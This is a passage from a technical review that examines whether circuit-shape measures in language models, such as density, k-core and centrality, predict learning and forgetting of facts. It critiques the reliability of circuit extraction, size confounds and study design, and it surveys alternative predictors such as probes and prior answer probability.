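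Circuit entropy, which Ou and colleagues introduced, uses the edge scores and ignores how the edges connect:

$$P(e) = \frac{|S(e)|}{\sum_{e'} |S(e')|}, \qquad H = -\sum_e P(e) \log P(e)$$

Low entropy means that a few edges carry most of the importance. If all five edges of the star have equal scores, $H$ is $\log 5$, or 1.61. If one edge has 96% of the total score and the others have 1% each, $H$ is 0.22. The chain would give the same values. The maximum, $\log m$, grows with the number of edges, so $H$ should be divided by $\log m$ when comparing circuits of different sizes. Ou and colleagues avoided the need for this by giving every circuit in a model the same number of edges.

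### Shape or size?

Several of these measures can largely reflect how many edges a circuit has. If two circuits have the same number of components, the one with more edges is denser. The mean k-core is also tied to the edge count, because in a circuit with $n$ components and $m$ edges it lies between $m/n$ and $2m/n$. Adding an edge between existing components can't lengthen the shortest path between any two of them, so it never lowers global efficiency. Density and mean k-core had the same correlation with learning in GPT-2 Large, 0.45, which is unsurprising given how closely both depend on edge count, so they should not be counted as independent evidence.

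The spread of eigenvector centrality depends on size in another way. The squared values add up to 1, so the spread can't exceed $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of components. This limit is lower for larger circuits, whatever their shape.

When the threshold is fixed, a circuit's size depends on how many edges are needed to reach it. Wu and colleagues found in two small models that importance was spread over more edges when a prompt pair produced only a small difference in output. A weakly learned concept might therefore need a larger circuit to reach the 70% threshold, which would make it look denser. This effect is the opposite of the reported rise in density with learning, so it can't explain that rise, but it could make the relationship look weaker than it is.

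Yao and colleagues compared their circuits with random graphs that had "the same number of edges", and the measures of those graphs had almost no correlation with learning or forgetting. If each random graph had as many edges as its own concept's circuit, this is good evidence that edge count does not explain the result, because the density of a random graph depends almost entirely on its edge count. But if every random graph had the same number of edges, the comparison doesn't test the effect of edge count. Their description doesn't make clear which they did. They could resolve this by reporting how well edge count alone correlates with learning and forgetting.

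### Would a second extraction find the same circuit?

Researchers usually compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. Two circuits of 100 edges each with an index of 0.56 share about 72 edges.

That is close to the average that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found for EAP-IG in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They randomly resampled each original dataset 100 times and repeated the whole extraction each time. Across three standard tasks and three models, the index averaged 0.561 and ranged from 0.33 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model to 1.00 for GPT-2 Small on matching verbs to subjects. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of the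 eight model-task combinations they list reached it.

Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Even when Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 Small exactly, the effect of a typical edge varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the two are equal, the standard error is 58% of the mean for an average over three prompts and 10% for an average over 100. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in image models also became steadily more stable as the number of samples grew. Circuits for concepts with three facts each are therefore likely to be less stable than the circuits in these tests, unless the researcher uses many wordings of each fact.

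Changing the method can affect a circuit more than changing the data. In the Llama model tuned to follow instructions, some combinations of settings gave circuits with an index of 0.07 to 0.09 against the most typical circuit for the task. Those circuits had between 3 and 33 edges, so a few swaps could change the index a lot, and larger concept circuits may agree more closely. But Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar problem with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed back through the network. The components that relevance patching and EAP-IG selected for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice of task.

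Studies disagree about how much a circuit depends on the wording of the prompts. Méloux and colleagues obtained an average index of 0.80 after paraphrasing the prompts, higher than they got by resampling. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each prompt separately and found that sentence templates in a verb-agreement task fell into two groups, with almost no overlap between the groups. The results may differ because averaging over many prompts hides differences between templates. Separate extraction may be the better guide for concept circuits, because the test sentences for one concept may describe what it can do, while those for another describe where it is found. The concepts' circuits could then differ because the test sentences differ.

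Wu and colleagues also propose a more stable score. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step the same weight, even if the component's output changes mostly during one of them. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in output during that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

Here $x^k$ is the $k$-th blend of the two inputs and $a^k$ is the output at that blend. When the data changed, CEAP circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, using about the same compute.

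More data and better scores may still not lead to a single circuit. Hanna and colleagues note that many circuits can reach the same level of performance, and the 70% rule does not single out one as the true circuit. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on a task about years, they obtained 330 circuits from GPT-2 Small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, which suggests that the search was finding something real. However, just seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues caution that this instability does not prove that several valid circuits exist, since edges close to the cutoff could also enter or drop out of a circuit by chance.

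A circuit can be stable without being very specific to its task. Li and Subramani disabled the components that recurred across examples of one task, and found that accuracy on that task fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they disabled another task's components. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward layers. Edges may distinguish tasks better than components do. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for unrelated tasks often had an edge overlap between 0.05 and 0.15, compared with at least 0.25 for components. Still, much of a concept circuit may be general-purpose, leaving a fairly small part to account for differences between concepts.

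### What noise does to a correlation

A measure of a circuit's shape can be stable even when the circuit's edges are not, because two circuits can have the same density without sharing any edges. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of summary, vectors averaged over the circuits. When the researchers resampled their data, the circuits' edges overlapped by only 0.58 to 0.77, but the averaged vectors were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97.

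The measure's reliability is therefore what matters for a forecast. To estimate the reliability of density, a researcher would extract each concept's circuit twice, using separate sets of wordings, and correlate the two lists of densities. Yao and colleagues report results for two thresholds and four models, but they don't report this correlation.

Reliability limits how strong a correlation can appear. If the circuit measure has reliability $r_X$ and the outcome has reliability $r_Y$, and their errors are independent, then

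$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_X r_Y}$$

This holds for ordinary correlations and approximately for rank correlations. With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation would be about 0.38. A weak correlation may therefore reflect a noisy extraction. Similarly, density may correlate more strongly with learning than another measure does because density is less noisy.

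Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability estimates the true correlation. This does not help a forecaster, who has only the noisy measure, but averaging several extractions does. Averaging four independent extractions with a reliability of 0.5 each raises the reliability to 0.8, and at 0.7 seconds per concept this is practical.

Noise shared by two measures can create a correlation between them, while independent noise can only weaken one on average. Yao and colleagues extracted circuits from held-out facts, apparently the same ones they used to score learning and forgetting. A wording that happens to be easy for the model could therefore affect both the circuit and the score. Using separate sets of wordings for the circuit and the score would remove this link, as it would for the two degrees.

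### Stability across training and scale

Early evidence on how circuits change during training was encouraging. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues studied how models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters carried out four simple tasks over 300 billion tokens of training. Individual attention heads often changed function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names into the answer after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The model could still do the task because other heads took over. For the John and Mary sentences, Tigges and colleagues tested three steps of the model's procedure at successive checkpoints and found that it stayed much the same once it had formed.

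They concluded that findings about a circuit at one point in training may well apply later. That still looks reasonable for the procedure a circuit carries out, but their own results support it less well for the circuit's shape. The number of components in a circuit could fluctuate considerably during training, with no clear pattern by model or task. It also grew with model size (correlations of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task), so raw counts from different models are not comparable.

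Later studies have found more change. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked models as they trained on mathematical tasks and found that edges changed two to three times as much as components, although both changed less as training went on. Li and Subramani followed a one-billion-parameter model through its main training and found that the share of components that recurred across examples of a task peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had steadier circuits from checkpoint to checkpoint, but when Méloux and colleagues resampled the data at a single checkpoint, circuits in the Llama models were less stable than those in GPT-2 Small.

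Some of the apparent change between checkpoints may come from the extraction. If two extractions at the same checkpoint overlap by only 0.56, an overlap of 0.5 between two checkpoints is weak evidence that training changed anything. Studies that follow circuits over time should therefore extract each one at least twice per checkpoint and report the overlap both within and between checkpoints.

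## What the main study of circuit shape, learning and forgetting found

The experiment with invented names is the main direct test of whether circuit shape correlates with learning and forgetting. Yao and colleagues measured the circuits of 500 concepts in GPT-2 Large and compared them with how much the model learned and later forgot about each one. They repeated the work in three newer models, LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B-Base. Concepts with denser and more centralised circuits tended to show both more learning and more forgetting, but it is much less clear that the circuits predicted either one.

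### The invented concepts

The dataset, called FICO (for "fictional concept"), starts from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday knowledge with millions of concepts and 34 types of relation. Yao and colleagues took their 1,000 words from two existing word lists and looked up facts about them in ConceptNet. They kept five kinds of fact: what category a thing belongs to, what it resembles or contrasts with, what its parts are, what it is like or can do, and where it is found. They dropped causes, events, desires, word origins and the catch-all relation "related to". If ConceptNet gave several answers for the same concept and relation, they kept only one, so that each prompt has one right answer. For example, a dog can run and guard a home, but FICO includes only one ability for it. GPT-5 then invented a name for each concept and wrote sentence templates for each relation.

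This design removes two sources of variation found in ordinary text. The names cannot have appeared in any model's earlier training data, and every fact has exactly 30 training sentences. The 92,250 sentences come to about 10.4 million tokens over the whole training. The researchers reshuffled the sentences before each pass, so no concept had the advantage of always coming last.

Some differences between concepts remain. The 500 test concepts have 1,586 facts in total, and the names of concepts with more facts appear more often. The facts about a concept also still fit together as they do in the real world, so a model trained on sentences saying that an unfamiliar creature has fur, four legs and an owner might predict that it barks. The test sentences are new wordings of facts the model trained on, so the test measures how well the model can reuse those facts.

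### The correlations

These are the rank correlations between circuit shape and the two outcomes for GPT-2 Large. Each percentage is the share of the model's performance that a circuit had to preserve.

| Measure | Learning, 70% | Forgetting, 70% | Learning, 80% | Forgetting, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Mean k-core | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Spread of eigenvector centrality | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
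| Global efficiency | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

An 80% circuit contains the 70% circuit plus the next edges in the ranking, so all the differences between the two thresholds come from those added edges. Given these differences, there is little reason to prefer any one of the four measures.

Yao and colleagues compared these results with two baselines. The average, spread and maximum of the edge scores, which ignore how the edges connect, had correlations of 0.13 to 0.28 with the outcomes. The same four measures of shape, computed on random graphs, had correlations between −0.08 and 0.07. Density's correlation was about 0.18 higher than that of the average edge score, a difference that chance would not easily produce with 500 concepts, so the arrangement or number of edges seems to carry information that the edge scores don't.

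The edge scores are a weak baseline, though. They come from the same attribution step as the circuits, so using them instead would save little computation. A forecaster would more likely start with the model's score on the concept after learning, the number of facts the concept has and the kinds of fact they are. Yao and colleagues have evidence that the kind of fact matters. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that a model learned synonyms and antonyms better after training on facts about categories than after training on biographies, by 64% of the average logit. The percentage has no clear meaning because a raw logit has no fixed zero, but the direction of the effect is still meaningful.

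The researchers interpret the main correlations to mean that a concept with a redundant, hub-dominated circuit is easier to learn but also easier to damage. They suggest that the hubs may be especially vulnerable, because later training that disturbs a few influential components would disturb the whole concept. They did not test this possibility by altering any hubs.

The correlations were generally weaker in the other models, and the lowest was 0.15. The pattern therefore extends beyond GPT-2, but its strength depends a good deal on the model. The first limitation the researchers list is model size, since most of the analysis concerns one model with about 0.7 billion parameters.

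### How strong is a correlation of 0.45?

The p-values for the shape measures in GPT-2 Large are all below $10^{-12}$. They rule out a correlation of zero, but with 500 concepts even a modest correlation has a tiny p-value. An interval is more useful. The usual method transforms the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly constant, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and transforms back:

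$$\operatorname{artanh}(0.45) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{500-3}} = 0.485 \pm 0.088$$

The ends of this range, 0.397 and 0.573, correspond to correlations of 0.38 and 0.52.

Squaring 0.45 gives 0.20, so density accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the concepts' ranks, but it improves predictions only slightly. Guessing the middle rank for every concept would typically be off by 144 places out of 500, while the best straight-line rule based on density would typically be off by 129. If the scores follow bell curves, the concept with the denser circuit would be the more forgotten in about 65 of 100 random pairs. With a correlation of 0.15, this falls to 55, close to the 50 expected by chance.

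The interval accounts only for chance in which concepts were tested, not for the effect of a different training run or a different way of extracting circuits. The extraction method seems to matter a lot. The earlier version of the paper gave correlations for density of 0.32 with learning and 0.38 with forgetting, for the same model, threshold and number of concepts. The average scores of the best-learned fifth of concepts are identical in the two versions, so the learning and forgetting scores probably stayed the same while the circuits changed. If so, revising the circuits changed the correlation with learning by 0.13, almost the full width of the interval.

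### How circuits changed during training

Yao and colleagues also tracked the four measures, averaged over concepts, across training checkpoints. As GPT-2 Large trained on the biographies, the measures rose at first, then gradually fell and levelled off. They followed a similar course in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The researchers suggest that the early rise may come from old concepts becoming temporarily entangled with new knowledge, and that the later fall may reflect the circuits settling into a weaker form.

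The extraction method may also explain part of this. The logit difference a circuit has to preserve shrinks as the model forgets, and a smaller difference may take more edges to reproduce. Circuits might therefore grow early in the biographies because there is less recall left. This would not explain why the measures fall again later. But once a concept's average logit difference has dropped to around zero, the 70% rule stops making sense, and a circuit extracted then may describe very little. Plotting the logit difference and the number of edges next to the four measures would show how much of the curve comes from the method.

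All four measures followed the same course within each stage of training, as expected if they mostly capture a single property. The same concept can have a sparse circuit at one checkpoint and a dense one at another, so the correlations in the table depend on which checkpoint the researchers used.

### The missing checkpoint

Yao and colleagues describe circuit measures as indicators of "future learning and forgetting", but they don't say at which checkpoint they extracted the circuits used in their table of correlations. It is therefore unclear whether either correlation could support a forecast.

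The circuits behind the table's correlations most likely come from the end of the learning stage. The model knows the concepts best then, and the researchers extracted circuits at that point for two later experiments, on replay and on multiple-choice questions. They also used the correlations to decide which measure should guide replay, which would make most sense if both sets of circuits came from the same stage.

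If the guess is right, the circuits were measured before the forgetting but after the learning. The correlation with learning would then mean that well-learned concepts end up with dense circuits. That is still interesting, but a developer couldn't use it to predict which new concepts a model will struggle with.

Yao and colleagues also put GPT-2 Large through the whole sequence twice. The model learned the concepts, trained on the biographies, and then did both again. In the earlier version of the paper, the correlations with learning over this longer sequence reached 0.425, compared with about 0.32 for a single round. Yao and colleagues take the stronger correlation as a possible sign that the model reuses structures it built earlier. The experiment could also have tested a real forecast of learning, because the model already had circuits for these concepts when the second round began.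 A circuit from the end of the first round could have been used to predict how much the model would regain in the second. But the published description doesn't say which circuits they compared with which gains, so the experiment may not have tested this.

### A circuit built from the outcome

Timing is only part of the problem. The researchers extracted each circuit from the same test facts that they used to score learning and forgetting, and the quantity the circuit has to preserve contains the score itself. Let $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the right answer's three scores, as above, and $w_1$ the wrong answer's logit after learning. For a circuit extracted at the end of the learning stage,

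$$M = s_1 - w_1, \qquad L = s_1 - s_0, \qquad F = s_1 - s_2$$

A higher $s_1$ raises the learning degree $L$, the forgetting degree $F$ and the logit difference $M$ that guides the extraction. So if a circuit's shape depends at all on $M$, it will correlate with both $L$ and $F$, even if it contains no information about the concept beyond how well the model knows it.

Shape may well depend on $M$, because weakly learned concepts may need more edges to pass the threshold. Extra edges make a circuit denser if they join components it already has, but they can make it less dense if they bring in new ones. For example, a circuit of 100 edges among 20 components has a density of 0.53, while a circuit of 150 edges among 40 components has a density of 0.19.

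A smaller, more compact circuit of this kind would tend to score higher on the other measures too. Mean k-core, which depends on the number of edges per component, would be between 5 and 10 for the compact circuit and between 3.75 and 7.5 for the sprawling one. Having fewer components also usually shortens paths, and it raises the maximum possible spread of centrality. All four positive correlations could therefore arise because well-learned concepts have compact circuits. This explanation is quite different from that of Yao and colleagues, who see redundancy in a dense circuit. Telling the two apart would require the number of components and edges in each circuit, and the correlation of each count with $s_1$.

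### Two outcomes that behave like one

The correlations in the learning and forgetting columns are almost the same, differing by at most 0.024 across the eight rows for circuit shape and the three for edge scores. If circuit shape carried information specific to forgetting, we would expect at least some measures to predict forgetting clearly better than learning.

The shared score $s_1$ is the likely reason, since it creates a correlation between the two degrees by itself. A partial correlation gives a rough idea of how much density says about forgetting among concepts with equal learning degrees. With $X$ for density,

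$$r_{XF \cdot L} = \frac{r_{XF} - r_{XL}\, r_{LF}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{XL}^2)(1 - r_{LF}^2)}}$$

Density has a correlation of 0.447 with learning and 0.459 with forgetting. If learning and forgetting correlate with each other at 0.5, the partial correlation between density and forgetting, controlling for learning, is 0.30. If they correlate at 0.9, the partial correlation is 0.14, and density accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variance in forgetting. Density's correlations with learning and forgetting differed more in the earlier version of the paper, so their near-equality may depend on how the circuits were extracted.

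The best-learned fifth of the concepts lost nearly their whole score on average, but their final scores still spanned a range of at least 6. Their scores after learning ranged from about 18 to 24, and their losses from about 14 to 26. A concept that lost 26 ended at −2 or below, even if it started at 24, and one that lost 14 ended at 4 or above, even if it started at 18. A forecast of forgetting should explain these differences in final score, which a correlation with the size of the loss doesn't isolate.

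### Were the random graphs the right size?

The near-zero correlations for random graphs rule out an effect of circuit size only if each random graph was the same size as the circuit it replaced. Figures in the earlier version of the paper suggest that the random graphs were not matched in size to individual circuits.

In that version, the real circuits had an average mean k-core of 30.27, with a standard deviation of 16.78. The random graphs averaged 38.69, with a standard deviation of only 2.42, and Yao and colleagues called the random graphs' measures "nearly constant by construction". Mean k-core is closely tied to the number of edges per component, so that number must also vary a lot across the real circuits. Random graphs matched to them one by one should have varied a lot too, so the random graphs were probably all about the same size. A measure that barely changes from one concept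 to the next, and changes only by chance, can't correlate with anything. Its near-zero correlation would then not be evidence about circuit size.

Size can dominate measures of this kind. *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* looks for small recurring patterns of connections in 99 graphs that trace how a model arrived at its outputs. The scores for how unusually common these patterns were had a correlation of 0.86 with the number of edges in the graph before normalisation, and −0.02 after it. These figures don't carry over to concept circuits, because the graphs and measures were different.

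Brain researchers have met the same problem, and *A Path Already Walked* (2026) explains which controls their graph measures need when applied to language models. Some measures should be compared against random graphs of the same density, while measures of how hubs connect to each other need random graphs that keep each component's number of connections but shuffle which components it connects to.

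For each concept, a researcher could generate many random graphs with the same number of components and edges as the real circuit, subtract their average global efficiency from the circuit's, and correlate the difference with forgetting. The same method would work for mean k-core and the spread of centrality. It can't work for density, because the random graphs would have exactly the same density as the circuit. A correlation between density and forgetting reflects only the number of edges relative to the number of components, regardless of how the edges are arranged.

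### The multiple-choice check

The clearest case of a circuit measured before the outcome comes from the second experiment and is reported in an appendix. In that experiment, GPT-2 Large learned recent real-world facts from a benchmark called AntiLeakBench. Yao and colleagues extracted the circuits before they trained the model on the biographies. The multiple-choice test had 994 questions, and the option the model gave the highest likelihood counted as its answer.

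They then took the 862 concepts that the model had answered correctly before the biographies, ranked them by the spread of eigenvector centrality in their circuits, and divided them into fifths. The model lost 67.6%, 61.9%, 58.4%, 53.2% and 50.9% of the answers in the five groups, from first to last. This test counts lost answers, so it avoids the arithmetic link between the two degrees.

The trend is unlikely to be chance, because the difference between the first and last fifths is 16.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 27. The difference in what the model remembered may be larger, because some of the retained answers are lucky guesses. After the correction for guessing, the model still knew about 10% of the facts in the first fifth and 32% in the last.

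However, the ranking only weakly predicts which individual answers will be lost. For a lost answer and a retained one picked at random, knowing which fifth of the ranking each falls in would put them in the right order about 57% of the time. A developer who checked only the first fifth of the answers would find 23% of all the losses, compared with 20% from checking a random fifth.

The direction of the result is also unclear, because Yao and colleagues do not state whether the first fifth has the smallest or the largest spread of centrality. If it has the largest, the result agrees with the correlations for the invented concepts, where a larger spread went with more forgetting. If it has the smallest, as is usual when numbering such groups, the relationship is reversed, and concepts with hub-dominated circuits kept more of their answers.

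Both results could be true. Suppose one concept's score falls from 22 to 6 and another's from 12 to 2, and the best wrong option scores 4 in both cases. The first concept loses 16 points and the second only 10, but the model still answers the first correctly and gets the second wrong. If well-learned concepts have more centralised circuits, they would show larger falls in logit but fewer lost answers. A wider spread of centrality would then indicate that the model is more likely to keep answering correctly, even though it correlates positively with forgetting degree.

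This affects which concepts to choose for rehearsal. In their replay experiment, Yao and colleagues rehearse the concepts with the highest circuit density, assuming these are the most at risk of being forgotten. The multiple-choice result doesn't directly contradict that choice, because it concerns the spread of centrality, but the two measures had nearly the same correlations with forgetting in the invented-names experiment. Labelling the two ends of the ranking, and repeating the analysis with density and with the model's score before it was trained on the biographies, would show which concepts are at risk and whether the circuit helps predict forgetting beyond what the score already predicts.

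## Measures that exist before the model has seen the fact

Researchers can't use a new fact's own circuit to predict whether a model will learn it, because the model doesn't yet have any recall of the fact for a circuit to reproduce. The usual rule for choosing edges doesn't work in that case.

If someone applied the 70% rule to one of the invented concepts before GPT-2 Large had been trained on it, the logit differences on its three facts would be accidents of wording. They might be 2.1, −1.6 and 0.1, which average 0.2, so any set of edges averaging at least 0.14 would pass. The problem is worse when the average is negative. If the full model averages −0.5, a set of edges that averages −2 passes with a ratio of 4, although it favours the wrong answers more strongly than the model does.

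EAP-IG would still score every edge, since it needs only gradients. Keeping a fixed number of edges, as Ou and colleagues did, then gives a circuit even at the starting checkpoint. But if the prompt is a name the model hasn't seen followed by "lives in the city of", that circuit can only show how the model handles sentences about where people live. It contains no recall of the person's city, and it probably looks much the same for any other unseen name.

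Possible substitutes are the circuits for related facts the model already knows, how the model represents the subject, the probability it already gives the answer, and properties of the whole model.

### Circuits for related facts

A model that can already output some people's employers presumably has a route for recalling employers, and it might use the same route to recall a new one. In experiments relevant to this idea, Ou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, which have between 0.1 and 1.3 billion parameters, on short biographies of 50,000 people. Each biography gave a birth date, city, field of study, university and employer. Some people appeared once and others up to 27 times. They extracted circuits for three of the relations from samples of 300 examples, grouped by how often the people appeared or by whether the model had already learned about them.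 Each circuit therefore describes a group of facts and can't rank the facts within it.

Ou and colleagues also tested circuits from one frequency group on the facts of another. Circuits extracted from rarely mentioned people did about as well on frequently mentioned people as the frequent group's own circuits, but the frequent group's circuits did poorly on rarely mentioned people. They conclude that the circuits are equally capable, and that recall of rare people fails because the model represents those people badly. If so, facts of the same kind would all share a circuit, and the circuit for a known fact would be a poor guide to which new facts of that kind a model will learn. The circuit could still help to compare one kind of fact with another.

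Another of their experiments tested how much the choice of edges matters. In GPT-2 Small, they took the edges of the circuits from four checkpoints and ran each set with the weights from every stage of training. Circuit entropy, which is low when a few edges carry most of the importance, fell quickly until the seventh of 25 passes through the text and more slowly after that. Two of the four checkpoints came before this turning point and two after it. Recall stayed constant with all four sets until the turning point and then improved, but it ended up 54% higher on average with the later two. The edges chosen before the model knew much were still useful once training had changed the weights.

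Both the turning point and the 54% gain describe learning that has already happened. A turning point is visible only once the curve has flattened. It came after four of 15 passes in GPT-2 Medium and after the first pass in the two larger models, so its timing in GPT-2 Medium would not have predicted its timing in the others. The 54% gain compares edges chosen in a model that already recalled many of the facts with edges chosen in one that recalled few, so some advantage was expected. To turn this comparison into a forecast, researchers would need to find a separate circuit for each of many groups of facts at the turning point, then check whether the groups with better circuits gained more from the remaining passes.

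A circuit can also work for some new facts and not others. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that had learned to answer two-step questions, such as where the author of a given book was born, and then taught them new facts. Models with a well-developed circuit could often answer immediately when the new fact was in the first step (who wrote the book), but when it was in the second (where the author was born), they identified the author and failed to give the birthplace. Models without the proper circuit still memorised the new facts but couldn't combine them. In this setting, the existing circuit affected what a model could do with a new fact more than whether it stored the fact.

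### How the model represents the subject

The most usable predictor in Ou and colleagues' work is the model's familiarity with the subject. One in five of their subjects was a celebrity with invented details, and throughout training the models recalled these details better than those of wholly invented people. Ou and colleagues compared the two groups but did not test how well familiarity predicts which individual facts a model will learn.

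The reason for the gap is uncertain. A fact may be easier to attach to a name that the model already associates with one person. The invented names were random combinations of three parts, so the model first had to learn to distinguish tens of thousands of them. The models are unlikely to have partly learned the answers beforehand, because the invented details would often contradict the real ones.

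Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, measured the representation of the subject directly. They started with relations a model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with a random word. For example, every place in Europe might get "crab" and every place in Asia "zebra". They trained the model on some of the places without explaining the rule, then tested it on others. A model that has learned that Paris goes with "crab" should also answer "crab" for Munich, but only if it uses what the two cities have in common.

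Before this training, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the original answer from the model's internal state at the subject's name. It compresses the state to 16 numbers, $z$, and predicts the answer with

$$\text{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are fitted weights. Its accuracy on subjects left out of the fit, minus the accuracy of always giving the commonest answer, measures how readable the relation is. Across 70 relations, this measure had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on the untrained subjects, in each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The model's ability to recall the original answers had a correlation of only 0.63 to 0.74. After the researchers controlled for recall, the numbers of answers and subjects, and how often the subjects appear in a large training corpus, readability still had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82.

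This measure is taken before the further training, and it predicts the outcome better than an obvious simpler measure does. But the outcome is how well the model sorts subjects it hasn't seen, not whether it learned the facts it trained on, since every model learned all of them. The measure is also closely related to the outcome, because the probe and the further-trained model both learn to sort the same subjects into the same groups and then have to sort unseen ones. The result suggests that someone who wants to compare relations can use a probe in place of a training run, which takes more compute.

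There is also some evidence that the probe carries information about individual subjects. When a trained model gave a wrong animal for a new place, Mehri and Schütze translated the animal back into the continent it stood for. That continent was among the probe's top three guesses for the place in 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. It was among the original model's own top three answers in 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Most of the errors remain unexplained.

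Similar methods can predict how models learn whole tasks. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) summarised each task as a function vector, a vector inside the model that represents what the task requires, and used its similarity to other tasks' vectors to predict how accuracy would develop during training. On tasks left out of the fit, the predictions explained between 67% and 84% of the variance, depending on the model. This would count as a forecast only if the vectors came from a checkpoint at which the model had not yet learned the task. Function vectors have the same problem as circuits at that point, because a task the model can't do may not have a meaningful vector.

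The relationship between a prior measure and an outcome is not always a steady rise or fall. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, repeated pairs of tokens in a prompt until six models had learned to predict the second token from the first. They chose the pairs to cover a wide range of similarity between the two tokens' representations. Pairs of moderate similarity moved apart as the model learned them. The effect was stronger when the second token also resembled many other tokens that could have followed the first.

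That experiment changed no weights and measured a change in representation, so it provides little evidence about which facts survive training. But it shows a weakness of rank correlations. If an effect is strongest in the middle of the range and equally weak at both ends, the rank correlation is zero however large the effect is. Ruling out an influence of similarity therefore requires plotting the data or comparing several bands of similarity.

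### The probability already on the answer

A model can give a fact some probability without ever stating it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, used this latent knowledge to predict how fast an eight-billion-parameter Llama model would learn 800 medical codes, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they asked the model for each code 50 times with random sampling and counted the fact as latent knowledge if the right code came up at least once.

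The model learned facts with latent knowledge after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, and the others after 11.4. Among the facts with latent knowledge, the average was 1.0 pass when at least 10% of the samples were right and 3.4 when fewer were. These are forecasts for individual facts from a measure taken beforehand, but the researchers fitted their statistical model to all the facts and didn't test it on new ones.

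That model estimates a hazard ratio, which compares how likely two facts are to be learned in the next pass if the language model hasn't learned either yet. Latent knowledge had a ratio of 2.72 (95% interval 1.98 to 3.73) after adjusting for three measures of how often the medical term and its code occur in databases and papers. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi call it the strongest predictor, but the ratios are in different units. The 2.72 compares facts with and without latent knowledge, while the 2.42 for the number of disease annotations compares facts one standard deviation apart. Two facts that differ by two standard deviations in annotations would have a ratio of about 5.9.

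Sampling is also a coarse measure. By the end of training, the model had learned 98.4% of the facts with latent knowledge, 69.7% of the others and 71.9% overall, which implies that only about 8% of the facts were in the first group. The measure can't distinguish among the remaining 92%. Fifty samples would miss an answer with a probability of 1% about three times in five, and one with a probability of 0.1% about 19 times in 20. The log-probability of the right code would separate all of these facts, and it takes one run of the model instead of fifty.

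The direction of such a forecast depends on how the researcher scores learning. If a fact starts with a high score $s_0$, the model should learn to answer correctly sooner, because the score has less far to rise. But the learning degree $s_1 - s_0$ subtracts the starting score, so if all facts end at about the same score, those that started highest will have the smallest learning degrees. A high prior probability can therefore predict both fast learning and a small learning degree. This is another reason to predict $s_1$ directly and include $s_0$ as a covariate.

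The study is too small to show much about facts the model already knew. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi followed 43 items from a similar set of codes for genes that the model had answered correctly, and it got 24 of them wrong at some point during training. The hazard ratio for latent knowledge was 0.86, but its interval ran from 0.16 to 4.65, so latent knowledge could be strongly protective or strongly harmful.

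Some forecasts don't need a model at all. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) predicted when models with 70 and 160 million parameters would acquire facts during their main training, using only counts of short word sequences in the training text. It defined the acquisition time $t$ of a fact as the first checkpoint after which the right answer's margin stayed above a fixed threshold, and measured it on a logarithmic scale:

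$$\tau = \log_2 (t / t_0)$$

Here $t_0$ is a fixed reference time. Without refitting, the predictor's error in $\tau$ was between 0.77 and 0.96 on new facts whose opening words did not overlap with those used to build it, so the predicted time was typically wrong by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. The predictor correctly predicted whether a model would acquire a fact at all in 79% to 85% of cases.

This study comes closer to a forecast than anything in the circuit literature, because it fixed its rule in advance and tested it on different facts. The models were small, and continual pretraining may work differently. But anyone with the training text can count words, and *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* likewise found that the frequency of a name was the strongest predictor of whether a model would learn updated facts about it. An internal measure is worth computing only if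 it improves on predictions made from such counts.

### Predicting where a new fact will spread

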